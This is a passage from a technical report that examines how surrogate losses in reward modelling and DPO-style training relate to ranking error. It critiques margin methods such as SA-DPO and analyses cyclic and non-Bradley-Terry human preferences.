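| 5 and −0.1 | 0.007 and 0.744 | 0.376 | 50% |

The second function has the lower logistic loss. Its larger margin on the first pair reduces the loss by 0.64, while misranking the second pair adds only 0.10.

### Two bounds on ranking error

Loss and error can only drift apart so far. A pair whose scores are tied or in the wrong order has a logistic loss of at least log 2, about 0.693, and no pair has a negative loss. The share of errors times 0.693 therefore cannot exceed the mean loss:

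ranking error ≤ logistic loss / log 2

The bound is 54% for the second function, close to its true error rate of 50%, but 93% for the first, which makes no errors. The bound becomes useful when the loss is small. A loss of 0.07, for example, allows at most 10% errors. A mean loss below 0.00007 on 10,000 training records means there are no errors, because a single error would contribute that much.

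With noisy labels the loss cannot get that low. If 80% of people prefer one response, the lowest possible expected logistic loss on the pair is 0.50. The bound then allows 72% errors, even though a correct ranking is wrong only 20% of the time. A loss of 0.50 could belong to a perfect scoring function on contested pairs or to a poor one on pairs with certain labels. It is more informative to look at the excess loss, meaning the loss minus the lowest possible loss. Wills and colleagues give a bound in these terms, which they present as a standard result and not a new one:

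excess ranking error ≤ √2 · √(excess logistic loss)

Here both minimums are over all possible predictors, including those that choose a separate number for each pair and have no scores at all.

The proof is short. Take a pair with η above one half that the model puts in the wrong order, so that its predicted probability q = σ(Δh) is below one half. The mistake adds 2η − 1 to the error on this pair, which is less than 2(η − q) because q is below one half. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about the KL divergence, limits the difference between the two probabilities:

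|η − q| ≤ √(KL(η, q)/2)

The KL divergence equals the excess logistic loss on the pair, so the mistake adds at most √2 times the square root of that excess loss. The inequality still holds after averaging over pairs, because the mean of the square roots is never more than the square root of the mean.

For η = 0.8 and a model that only slightly prefers the wrong response, the excess loss is 0.193. The bound on the increase in ranking error is 0.62 and the true increase is 0.6, so a bound of this kind could not be much tighter. Because of the square root, however, guaranteeing a ranking error within 10 percentage points of the minimum requires an excess loss of at most 0.005, and guaranteeing one within 1 point requires at most 0.00005. Developers rarely know the excess loss this precisely.

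Both bounds also require the loss and the error to be measured on the same distribution, so a low training loss guarantees few errors only on the training pairs. Wills and colleagues extend their bound to new pairs by adding terms for limited data, network size and preferences that do not fit scores. With 10,000 records and scores between −2 and 2, the allowance for chance alone adds 0.11 to the excess loss at 95% confidence, which permits 47 percentage points of extra ranking error. Lowering that limit to 10 points would take nearly five million records. Accuracy on held-out pairs is far more informative than such a guarantee.

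### The best available loss on near-synonyms

Mohri and Zhong study a different kind of guarantee. A real model cannot represent every predictor, so they compare it with the best function in its own hypothesis set. They look for a bound of the form

ranking error − lowest ranking error in the set ≤ Γ(loss − lowest loss in the set)

that holds for every scoring function in the set and every distribution of records. Γ is a non-decreasing function that is continuous at zero. (The full version has correction terms on both sides, which vanish in the proof below.) If Γ(0) were zero, a model whose loss approached the best in its set would also approach the best ranking error. Mohri and Zhong prove that for many hypothesis sets Γ is at least 1 everywhere, so the bound only establishes that the error is at most 100%.

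The theorem has three conditions. The set of scoring functions must be able to put any pair of responses in either order (regularity). It must contain the zero function, which gives every response a score of zero. And for any positive ε, however small, there must be a pair whose score difference is smaller than ε under every function in the set. The paper's term for this last condition is equicontinuity, though it is weaker than the usual definition. Near-synonymous responses are the natural example of such a pair. Suppose a reward model has score v · φ(x, y), the weight vector v has length at most 10, and two responses have representations only 0.001 apart. Then no choice of weights can separate their scores by more than 0.01.

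For the proof, let the data consist of this one pair, and let annotators always prefer the second response. The functions in the set then have the following losses:

| Function | Lead of the better response | Logistic loss | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order, widest lead | 0.01 | 0.688 | 0 |
| Zero function | 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Wrong order, widest lead | −0.01 | 0.698 | 1 |

The zero function has an error of 1 because Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a prediction that the first response wins. Its loss is only 0.005 above the best in the set, but its ranking error is 1 above the best, so Γ(0.005) must be at least 1. If we choose responses that are closer and closer together, the difference in loss shrinks toward zero while the difference in error stays at 1. By continuity, Γ(0) is at least 1, and so is Γ everywhere else.

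The result does not depend on how one counts ties. Under the half-credit rule, the zero function's error is 0.5, which would prove only that Γ is at least one half. But the function in the last row of the table puts the pair strictly in the wrong order, so its error is 1 under any tie rule. Its loss exceeds the best by at most ε, so letting ε shrink gives the same conclusion as before.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved a similar theorem three years earlier, in *Ranking with Abstention*, for general ranking problems, using linear functions and neural networks with bounded weights. Their remedy was to let the model abstain, for a fixed penalty, when two items are closer together than a chosen distance. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten numbered classes, by training a network to put pairs of images in order of class number. The error was 8.33% without abstention.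 When the network abstained on the closest pairs with a penalty of 0.1 each, the average loss fell to 8.25%, a difference within the variation between runs. The results at other penalties imply that the network abstained on about 7% of pairs and would have ordered about 11% of those wrongly, compared with 8% of the rest. Close pairs were therefore somewhat harder, but far from the theorem's worst case. However, closeness here meant similar pixel values, which is a crude measure of whether two photographs are hard to tell apart.

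### Which models meet the condition

The equicontinuity condition requires one limit on the score difference that applies to every function in the set. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models satisfy this condition because they are continuous functions, but continuity does not guarantee a shared limit. In the example above, the limit came from the cap on the weights. Without the cap, multiplying the weights by 1,000 would turn a lead of 0.01 into a lead of 10. If a set can order every pair and contains every positive multiple of its functions, the score difference has no limit for any pair, and the theorem does not apply.

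*Mind the Gap* also contains a positive result that relies on this kind of scaling. Mohri and Zhong prove that if a finite set of pairs has certain and consistent labels, and the model can order those pairs correctly, then a logistic loss approaching zero implies no ranking errors. (The bound with log 2 leads to the same conclusion without scaling.) In this part of the paper, they describe language models as having unbounded outputs, which is hard to reconcile with the condition for the negative theorem.

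The negative theorem is more convincing when training is limited. A developer who stops after a few hundred steps, penalizes large weights or trains only a small add-on to the network can reach only a restricted set of functions. Those functions may well give near-synonyms only slightly different scores.

### Loss near zero and loss near the best in the set

The abstract of *Mind the Gap* claims more than the theorem proves. It states that one can minimize the surrogate loss to zero and still have an arbitrarily high ranking error, and the lay summary describes a model that appears perfect on the surrogate but ranks responses incorrectly. In the proof, however, every function has a loss of about 0.69, the value at the start of training, and only the excess loss over the best function in the set is near zero. The bound with log 2 rules out a loss near zero with many ranking errors. A model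 that "cheats" by shrinking its score differences, as the summary puts it, would have a loss that never improved.

The theorem is also consistent with the bound that Wills and colleagues give. Among all possible predictors, the lowest loss on the near-synonymous pair is zero, because its label is certain. The zero function's excess loss is therefore 0.69, and the bound on its excess error is 1.18. Excess error cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not restrict it. Under both results, the loss gives no information about the order of this pair. The results subtract different minimum losses, and a restricted model's lowest loss on near-synonyms is far above an unrestricted model's.

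The ranking error caused by near-synonymous pairs can't exceed their share of the dataset. If they make up 5% of the pairs and the model orders all the others correctly by a wide margin, the total ranking error is at most 5% and the loss is about 0.035. The theorem reaches 100% error only because it allows a dataset made up entirely of near-synonymous pairs.

The effect on ranking error also depends on whether annotators prefer one response to the other. If they choose between two paraphrases at random, η is one half and ranking them either way gives the same error. The proof requires two responses that are almost the same to the model but not to people. Examples would include two answers that are identical except that one recommends 5 mg of a drug and the other 50 mg, and the reasoning pairs that Xie and colleagues examined.

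### When the exact minimum ranks most pairs wrongly

The negative theorem concerns functions whose loss is close to the lowest in the set. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) proved in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that even the function with the lowest loss can have an error rate close to 100% when another function in the set makes few errors. Their result is about classification with linear functions, but it also applies to pairs.

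Suppose a score depends only on length, h = θ × (length in hundreds of words), and training can choose θ. In 90% of pairs the better response is one word longer. In the other 10% the better response is 100 words shorter. A positive θ favors longer responses and gets 10% of pairs wrong, while a negative θ gets 90% wrong. The expected logistic loss is

0.9 · log(1 + exp(−0.01θ)) + 0.1 · log(1 + exp(θ))

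and its minimum is at θ = −3.04, where the loss is 0.642. Every positive θ has a loss above 0.693. Training to the exact minimum therefore produces a function with 90% errors. The pairs that differ by one word barely respond to θ, so the few pairs with a large difference in length decide its sign.

A model with more features could avoid this problem by using something other than length. But with any restricted hypothesis set, pairs of responses with very different representations can determine the fit and leave many pairs with similar representations misranked.

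Ben-David and colleagues also found a condition that limits the error. Suppose some function in the set orders all but a share ν of the pairs correctly by a lead of at least 1, and no score difference exceeds B. The function that minimizes the hinge loss then has an error of at most (B + 1)ν, which is 11% when B = 10 and ν = 1%. This is because the good function has a hinge loss of zero on most pairs and at most B + 1 on the rest, and the hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 ranking loss. No convex surrogate can improve on this worst case by more than a factor of two. A wide lead helps here if the model can achieve it on the data, and the standard hinge loss is enough to benefit from it.

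### Adding a margin to the loss

Mohri and Zhong propose a margin as the remedy for their negative theorem. They replace the surrogate Φ(w·Δh) with a shifted version:

Φ(w·Δh − γ)

With a margin γ, the logistic loss becomes log(1 + exp(γ − w·Δh)). If γ = 1, a tie has a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.69, and the preferred response has to score 1 higher than the other for the loss to fall to 0.69. The factor that scales the gradient changes from σ(−w·Δh) to σ(γ − w·Δh), which at a tie raises it from 0.5 to 0.73. When the preferred response has only a narrow lead, the gradient that widens it is therefore larger than it would be without the margin.

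The margin does not change which function wins in the opening example:

| Score differences | Ranking error | Loss, γ = 0 | Bound on error, γ = 0 | Loss, γ = 1 | Bound on error, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0% | 0.644 | 93.0% | 1.241 | 94.5% |
| 5 and −0.1 | 50% | 0.376 | 54.2% | 0.703 | 53.5% |

The function with 50% errors still has a much lower loss. A fixed γ does not correct the length example either. At θ = 0, the slope of the shifted loss is the old slope multiplied by 2σ(γ). This factor is positive, so the slope keeps its sign and the minimum stays at a negative θ for every γ.

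The bounds in the table come from Mohri and Zhong's main positive theorem, which looks more complicated than it is. Let L be the mean shifted loss of the scoring function. Let a and b be the lowest shifted loss and the lowest ranking error that the set can reach on each pair separately, averaged over pairs. Once the definitions are filled in, the theorem reads

ranking error − b ≤ (L − a)/Φ(−γ) + [a/Φ(−γ) − b]

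The term in square brackets is what they call the margin approximation gap. Both a and b cancel, which leaves

ranking error ≤ L/Φ(−γ)

Mohri and Zhong give this simpler form themselves. It holds because a pair in the wrong order has a shifted loss of at least Φ(−γ). The same argument works without a margin, at γ = 0, where Φ(0) is log 2 for the logistic loss, and it gives the bound from the start of this section. For the logistic loss, a positive γ makes the bound looser on every pair that the model orders correctly, and tighter only on the pairs it gets wrong.

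This largely undermines the claim that margins are mathematically necessary. The negative theorem rules out a useful bound in terms of the excess loss alone. The positive theorem avoids this problem by adding the approximation gap to the bound, which would also work at γ = 0. On the near-synonymous pair from the proof, with γ = 1, the gap is 0.994, so the positive theorem guarantees only that the best function in the set has an error of at most 99.4%.

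Mohri and Zhong prove a guarantee for the case where the scores themselves have a margin. If every function in the set separates every pair by at least γ, and the set contains functions that separate each pair by exactly γ in either direction, the excess error is at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ (again leaving out the correction terms). They acknowledge that ordinary networks cannot meet this condition. If a continuous score difference is positive for one prompt and negative for another, it must pass through zero somewhere in between. The shifted loss encourages large score differences but does not ensure them, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

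Margins can also make the scores overstate how much people agree. At η = 0.8, a margin of 1 moves the minimum of the logistic loss from a score difference of 1.39 to 2.15, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.90, although the order is still right. At η = 0.5 the best difference remains zero, so a margin does not by itself create a preference between two synonyms if the labels are balanced. The risk is greater when a dataset has one label per pair, because the model can then fit that single label, and the margin strengthens the training signal to do so.

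### Earlier uses of a margin

Developers used margins in preference training well before this theory. SimPO subtracts a fixed margin from its score difference. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, instead made the margin grow with the difference in quality between the two responses, as measured by human ratings or an automatic score. Setting the offset to zero gives ordinary DPO. They derived the loss by adding Gumbel noise to each score and calculating the probability that the preferred response leads by more than the offset, which is σ(Δh − offset). In their experiments on steering movie reviews toward positive sentiment, 66% to 100% of the runs with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence used the offset, depending on dataset size.

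Later methods differ in which pairs they emphasize most. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), tested on only one summarization task, weights each pair individually and amplifies those with a small difference, which is almost the reverse of the offset method. *AMaPO* sets the margin according to whether the model already ranks the pair correctly. It argues that a small margin gives misranked pairs too little gradient, and that the margins in DPO and SimPO do not adapt to this.

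IPO has a margin of a different kind, the target μ in its squared loss:

(w·Δh − μ)²

Mohri and Zhong treat μ as a built-in margin and attribute IPO's robustness to it. A pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least μ², so the ranking error is at most the loss divided by μ², a bound like the earlier ones. But the squared loss also penalizes score differences that are too large. With μ = 1, a difference of 3 in the right order has the same loss, 4, as a difference of 1 in the wrong order. The expected loss is lowest at Δh = μ(2η − 1), which is never more than μ and equals 0.6 when μ = 1 and η = 0.8. The logistic loss, by contrast, pushes the score difference toward infinity when the labels are certain. IPO's robustness may come from its upper limit on the optimal score difference at least as much as from any minimum difference.

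### A margin that grows with semantic distance

A fixed margin treats all pairs alike. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware DPO, or SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to how different the two responses are:

log(1 + exp(τ·d(y, y') − w·Δh))

In the SA-DPO experiments, d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The margin is d multiplied by a constant τ. With τ = 3.4, the value used in one experiment, a near-synonymous pair with d = 0.02 has a margin of 0.07 and a pair with d = 0.4 has a margin of 1.36. At a tie, the gradient is multiplied by 0.52 for the first pair and 0.80 for the second, so SA-DPO trains less strongly on near-synonyms than on distinct pairs. That makes sense if people hardly care which paraphrase they get, but it is the wrong way round for the two drug doses.

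The difference from the offset method is clearest when quality and similarity diverge:

| Pair | DPO with an offset | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two paraphrases of equal quality | Small margin | Small margin |
| Two very different answers of equal quality | Small margin | Large margin |
| Two nearly identical answers, one with a serious error | Large margin | Small margin |

Mohri and Zhong suggest other distances. One is the number of edits that separate the responses. They recommend it for code so that small syntax errors matter less, although a single missing bracket can stop a program from running. Another is the difference between the responses' scores from a trusted reward model, which makes SA-DPO a version of DPO with an offset.

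The theorem that supports SA-DPO applies to a slightly different loss from the one used in training. It divides the loss on each pair by Φ(−τ·d), which in the example gives the near-synonymous pair about 2.2 times the weight of the distinct one. Mohri and Zhong also argue that with a uniform margin, a single pair of very similar responses would make the constant 1/Φ(−γ) become very large, but for the logistic loss it never exceeds 1/log 2, or about 1.44.

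### The synonym experiment

To test SA-DPO on near-synonyms, Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 pairs of responses that differ in wording but not in meaning. Ordinary DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO with 0.003. They conclude that DPO's loss stopped falling because its uniform margin required a preference between responses that mean the same thing.

But ordinary DPO has no margin, and its loss at any given score difference is lower than SA-DPO's, so a stricter requirement cannot explain its higher final loss. SA-DPO was supposed to relax the distinction between synonyms, but its final score difference between them was 6.32, almost four times DPO's 1.70.

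The margin alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If SA-DPO used edit distance, its margin on these pairs was below 0.5. If the score difference grows at a rate proportional to the factor that scales the gradient, reaching 6.32 with a margin of 0.5 would take about 55 times as much training as reaching 1.70 without one. Some other difference in the settings or optimization probably contributed. A method with a fixed margin, such as SimPO, would have been the right baseline for the claim.

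### Accuracy and response quality with SA-DPO

The experiments on ordinary preference data are more favorable. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 20,000 UltraFeedback records and split the test pairs at the median semantic distance. They call the closer half ambiguous, although they measured similarity and not disagreement between annotators. Averages over five runs were:

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
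|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct half | 0.766 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| Ambiguous half | 0.716 | 0.722 | 0.734 |
| Hardest pairs (the most ambiguous 20%) | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.700 |

SA-DPO is 11 points more accurate than DPO on the hardest pairs but only about 2 points more accurate on each half of the test set. These figures imply that its whole advantage in the ambiguous half comes from the closest pairs, and that DPO is more accurate on the rest. If the hardest pairs are the closest fifth of the whole test set, they make up 40% of the ambiguous half, and accuracy on the other 60% must be 0.800 for DPO, 0.770 for SimPO and 0.757 for SA-DPO. If they are the closest fifth of the ambiguous half, the three methods are nearly level on the rest, with DPO slightly ahead.

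On a second dataset, Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k, a Qwen2.5 7B model trained with SA-DPO reached 0.798 on distinct pairs and 0.746 on ambiguous ones. SimPO reached 0.787 and 0.733, and DPO reached 0.774 and 0.727. Mohri and Zhong set τ so that the average margin matched the 0.7 they had chosen for SimPO, which makes the comparison fairer. But SimPO also differs from SA-DPO in using no reference model and dividing by length. Comparing SA-DPO with DPO at a fixed margin of 0.7 would have isolated the effect of semantic distance.

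The Qwen model trained with SA-DPO also beat the DPO version in 58.5% of comparisons on 200 conversational prompts, as judged by PairRM, a small model trained to compare two responses. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%, so the result favors SA-DPO, but its advantage could be very small.

### Three losses on noisy labels

Mohri and Zhong also claim that the shape of the surrogate matters when a model can produce only limited score differences. If the largest possible difference is K, the bound on the ranking error is at least Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ), even for a perfect ranking. For K = 1 and a margin of γ = 3, this minimum is 0.70 for the logistic loss and 0.42 for the cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u)³, where u is the lead minus the margin. They conclude that losses that grow faster for wrongly ordered pairs give better guarantees. But a smaller margin also lowers the minimum, which at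 γ = 0 is 0.45 for the logistic loss and zero for the cubic hinge.

To test the claim, Mohri and Zhong trained models on HH-RLHF for 550 steps with a margin of 1, using LoRA, a technique that updates only a small set of added weights. Final accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge loss. They do not specify whether they measured accuracy on training pairs or held-out pairs. This matters because 99.7% on held-out pairs would require both agreement between people and the model's predictions of their choices to be almost perfect. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, and flagged 39% of HH-RLHF's records as possibly noisy. That estimate is rough, and the flagged labels may include honest minority opinions, but if even 5% of labels were unpredictable, a model could not be expected to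 reach 99.7% on held-out pairs.

The figures are almost certainly accuracies on the training pairs. If so, they show how quickly a model trained with each loss fits the labels, including wrong ones. The cubic hinge loss fits them quickly because its slope is steep. At a tie with γ = 1, its slope is 12, compared with 0.73 for the logistic loss. If the model correctly favors a response by 4 points but the label is wrong, the slope of the cubic hinge loss is 108, while that of the logistic loss stays below 1. With the cubic hinge loss, a few wrong labels can therefore have a very large effect on training.

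Ben-David and colleagues rank the losses in nearly the opposite order, based on how much a small share of badly fitting points can affect the error. In the worst case, the minimizer's error grows in proportion to the score limit B for the hinge loss, at least as fast as B² for the squared hinge loss, and exponentially in B for the exponential loss. The logistic loss behaves much like the hinge loss. This comparison seems more relevant for labels as noisy as those in HH-RLHF.

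### A separate test of margins

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared several margin methods under the same conditions. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3 and set the margins by how strongly annotators preferred the winner, not by semantic distance. A Skywork reward model compared each method's responses with DPO's on two sets of prompts. The win rates over DPO were:

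| Method | 1B, 400 prompts | 1B, 800 prompts | 8B, 400 prompts | 8B, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a margin proportional to preference strength | 50.5% | 50.6% | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| DPO with an offset | 53.9% | 51.4% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| SimPO | 54.1% | 51.2% | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Khorasani and colleagues' full method | 62.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 65.3% |

Adding a margin alone made no detectable difference for the small model and helped the larger one slightly (95% confidence interval 51% to 58% on the 800 prompts). These intervals account only for the choice of prompts and not for variation between training runs, because each method was trained only once.

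Besides using the margin, the full method divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length, and divides the score difference minus the margin by a number that a separate network learns for each prompt. That number changes how steeply the loss rises as the score difference falls below the margin. Without it, the 8B model's win rate on the 800 prompts was 56.6%, close to the 54.8% for the margin alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from adjusting the loss to the prompt. SimPO's 58.9% is about the same as SA-DPO's 58.5% in Mohri and Zhong's test, although the judges, models and data differ, and SimPO uses one fixed margin for every pair.

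## Three responses that no single score can reproduce

A scoring function can only represent preferences that fit a single order. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6. No scoring function h satisfies h(A) > h(B) > h(C) > h(A), so every scoring function ranks at least one of these pairs against the majority.

A predictor that judges each pair separately can choose the majority preference every time, which gives an error of 0.4. The order A, B, C matches the majority on the first two pairs but not the third, so its ranking error is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.467. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B have the same error. The other three orders match the majority on only one pair and have an error of 0.533.

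Logistic training does not find the best of these orders. Each response wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the expected logistic loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. With half credit for ties, the error is then 0.5, which is worse than the best order's 0.467. On a finite dataset the scores come out slightly unequal, and which of the six orders they give depends on chance.

This balance depends on annotators comparing the three pairs equally often. If only 10% of comparisons were between C and A, and the rest were split evenly between the other two pairs, people's preferences would still be cyclic, but logistic training would learn the order A, B, C, with an error of 0.42.

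### A consistent majority with a different winner

Preferences can also defeat the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose

η(A, B) = 0.51, η(B, C) = 0.99, η(A, C) = 0.51.

The majority order is A, B, C. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 51% of its comparisons, B 74% and C 25%. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B first, as in the earlier example where B almost always beat C. They predict that A beats B with probability 0.33, B beats C with probability 0.81 and A beats C with probability 0.69.

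The 0-1 ranking loss hardly registers the reversal:

| Order | Error on A and B | Error on B and C | Error on A and C | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (majority) | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.330 |
| B, A, C (Bradley-Terry fit) | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.337 |

A developer would need about 10,000 test comparisons of A with B before a 51% majority was two standard errors from an even split. The logistic loss is much more sensitive to the same choice. It is 0.580 at the best fit and at least 0.606 for any score that puts A level with or above B.

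The Borda count is a voting rule that orders candidates by their share of wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training combines people's preferences by this rule. Predicted and actual win rates match at the minimum of the loss, so if all responses face the same mix of opponents, a higher score always means a higher win rate. The result also requires a model that can give every response any score.

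The Borda count can overrule a clear majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that if everyone prefers one response to another, the rule still ranks that response higher.

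The majority order is not obviously the better one. In the first example, A barely beats B and C, while B almost never loses to C. Someone who had to choose one response for everybody could reasonably choose B.

### The triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from the Bradley-Terry model with the log-odds of the preference, f(y, y') = log(η/(1 − η)). Under the model, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, and such differences cancel around any three responses:

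[h(A) − h(B)] + [h(B) − h(C)] + [h(C) − h(A)] = 0

The sum f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) therefore measures the misfit of one triple, and its square, averaged over three responses drawn at random, is the triangle-curl. Wills and colleagues prove that the triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The two examples above compare as follows with the first one in the report, where the preference probabilities were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9:

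| | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | Cycle at 0.6 | 0.51, 0.99, 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-odds around the triple | 0.04 | 1.22 | 4.60 |
| Excess logistic loss of the best scores | 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.099 |
| Lowest possible ranking error | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.330 |
| Ranking error of the best order | 0.200 | 0.467 | 0.330 |
| Ranking error of the Bradley-Terry fit | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.337 |

The sum is almost four times as large for the preferences without a cycle as for the cycle. A large triangle-curl means that scores will predict the probabilities badly, but the preferences can still rank the responses consistently.

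The upper bound on the excess logistic loss has two parts. Let s*(x, y) be the average log-odds of y against a randomly drawn response. Then the best scoring function in a hypothesis set satisfies

excess logistic loss ≤ (1/8) · (mean squared error in fitting the differences of s*) + (1/24) · triangle-curl

The first part shrinks as the network grows, but the second depends only on people's preferences. The constant 1/24 is the product of 1/3 and 1/8. No score's differences come closer to the log-odds than those of s*, and their mean squared error is one third of the triangle-curl. The excess logistic loss is at most one eighth of the squared error, because the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4.

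There is a lower bound too. If all true and predicted probabilities lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ, then

excess logistic loss ≥ (δ²/6) · triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues draw the responses independently, so a draw may repeat a response and contribute nothing to the triangle-curl. For the cycle, the triangle-curl is therefore (2/9) × 1.22² = 0.329 and the excess loss is 0.0134. The bounds on that loss are close together, at 0.0088 and 0.0137. For the second example, they are 0.00008 and 0.196, too far apart to be very informative, because a probability of 0.99 forces δ below 0.01.

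A larger network or more data therefore cannot remove this part of the loss. This obstacle is separate from the one Gopalan and colleagues studied, where a score fits the preferences but the language model's limited policy class cannot represent it. The lower bound applies only to the logistic loss. The calibration inequality converts an upper bound on excess loss into an upper bound on excess ranking error, but this lower bound does not imply a minimum number of ranking errors.

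The triangle-curl is also hard to measure. Estimating it requires accurate preference probabilities for all three pairs among the same three responses, which few datasets provide. The triangle-curl is also infinite or undefined if any of the three preferences is unanimous. Wills and colleagues leave building an estimator to future work.

### Cycles from people with consistent preferences

Pooled preference data can contain a cycle even if no individual's preferences are cyclic. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, known from elections, and such a cycle of majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle.

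The same happens if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If everyone's first choice scores 2 above their second and their second scores 2 above their third, A beats B with probability 0.88 in the first and third groups and 0.02 in the second, so the pooled probability is 0.59. By symmetry, it is also 0.59 for B over C and for C over A. These probabilities are close to those in the cycle at the start of this section.

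Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study a reward model that learns from such a pool through a representation of the responses. They split its excess logistic loss into an embedding loss, which comes from responses that the representation cannot distinguish, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that the representation preserves but no score can fit. In their example, the pooled preferences form a cycle at 2/3, and two binary features describe the three responses. The first feature alone does not distinguish two of the responses. Using both features distinguishes all three, but it also preserves the cycle, which no score can fit.

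With or without the extra feature, the best scores are equal and the excess loss on each pair is 0.057, so the total loss in this example is the same. The feature only turns embedding loss into agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a representation can be too rich as well as too poor. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and other data, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate representation size. But if a richer representation keeps all the information in a poorer one, a model using it can produce the same scores as the poorer model, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. The extra loss at larger sizes probably came from the fitting procedure or from the limits their theory places on the scores, not from the cycles.

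### What pooling does to average usefulness

Ranking error counts every comparison equally, however strongly the person prefers one response to the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead evaluates a method by the average utility that users get from the final model. In its setup, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers y to y' with probability σ(ρ · [u(y) − u(y')]), where ρ measures how decisively people choose. (The paper writes β for ρ, which is unrelated to the β in DPO.) The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

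Some distortion is unavoidable. Take ρ = 5 and suppose 20% of users have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for everything else, while the other 80% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for everything else. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel, so every pair splits almost exactly 50–50. A is about 2.5 times as useful on average as any other response, but single comparisons from anonymous users cannot reveal it. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

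(ρ/2) · (1 + exp(−ρ))/(1 − exp(−ρ))

which is 2.53 at ρ = 5. Without a KL limit, RLHF amounts to the Borda count, and its distortion is at most the square of this number, 6.4.

With a KL limit on how far the model may move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in ρ. For an example at ρ = 5, suppose 97% of users have utilities of 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, and the other 3% have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for the others. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. B beats C 3.6% of the time, mostly because of the 3% who favor it, and A does so 3.2% of the time, so B gets the higher score. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit keeps RLHF from teaching the model to write it. RLHF then has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B, even though A is more than six times as useful on average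 and would win 71% of direct comparisons with B. Those comparisons are so rare in the data that getting them wrong adds almost nothing to the ranking error.

### How common cycles are

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) argue that cycles are nearly certain. They first prove that, if there are no exact ties, some score agrees with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Agreeing with every majority is a weaker requirement than satisfying the Bradley-Terry model. In the second example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 agree with every majority, but no scores reproduce the probabilities.

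They then suppose that at least three annotators each rank n responses at random. The probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 very quickly as n grows. (Dong and colleagues say this probability grows with the number of annotators, but the theorem doesn't cover that.) The conclusion also holds when some responses tend to rank higher than others, as long as their relative strengths stay within fixed limits.

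Three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle in the majority preference. If all rankings are equally likely and 300 responses are divided into 100 separate triples, the chance that no triple is cyclic is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

The theorem is about whether at least one cycle exists, but the share of cyclic triples stays at 5.6% however many responses there are. If every prompt had three responses, the best order would have an extra error of 0.11 on the cyclic triples and none on the rest, an average of 0.6 percentage points. Random rankings are also close to the worst case, because they imply that people hardly agree on which responses are good. When Liu and colleagues instead drew the population shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the populations had a cycle.

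Evidence from real judgments is limited, because most preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt, and two responses cannot form a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three AI judges on long answers to questions and found that GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of testable cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%.

Such rates do not show that the underlying preferences are cyclic. The example with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 has a clear majority order, yet collecting one label for each pair would produce a cycle 11% of the time by chance. Distinguishing real cycles from noise requires many judgments of the same pairs.

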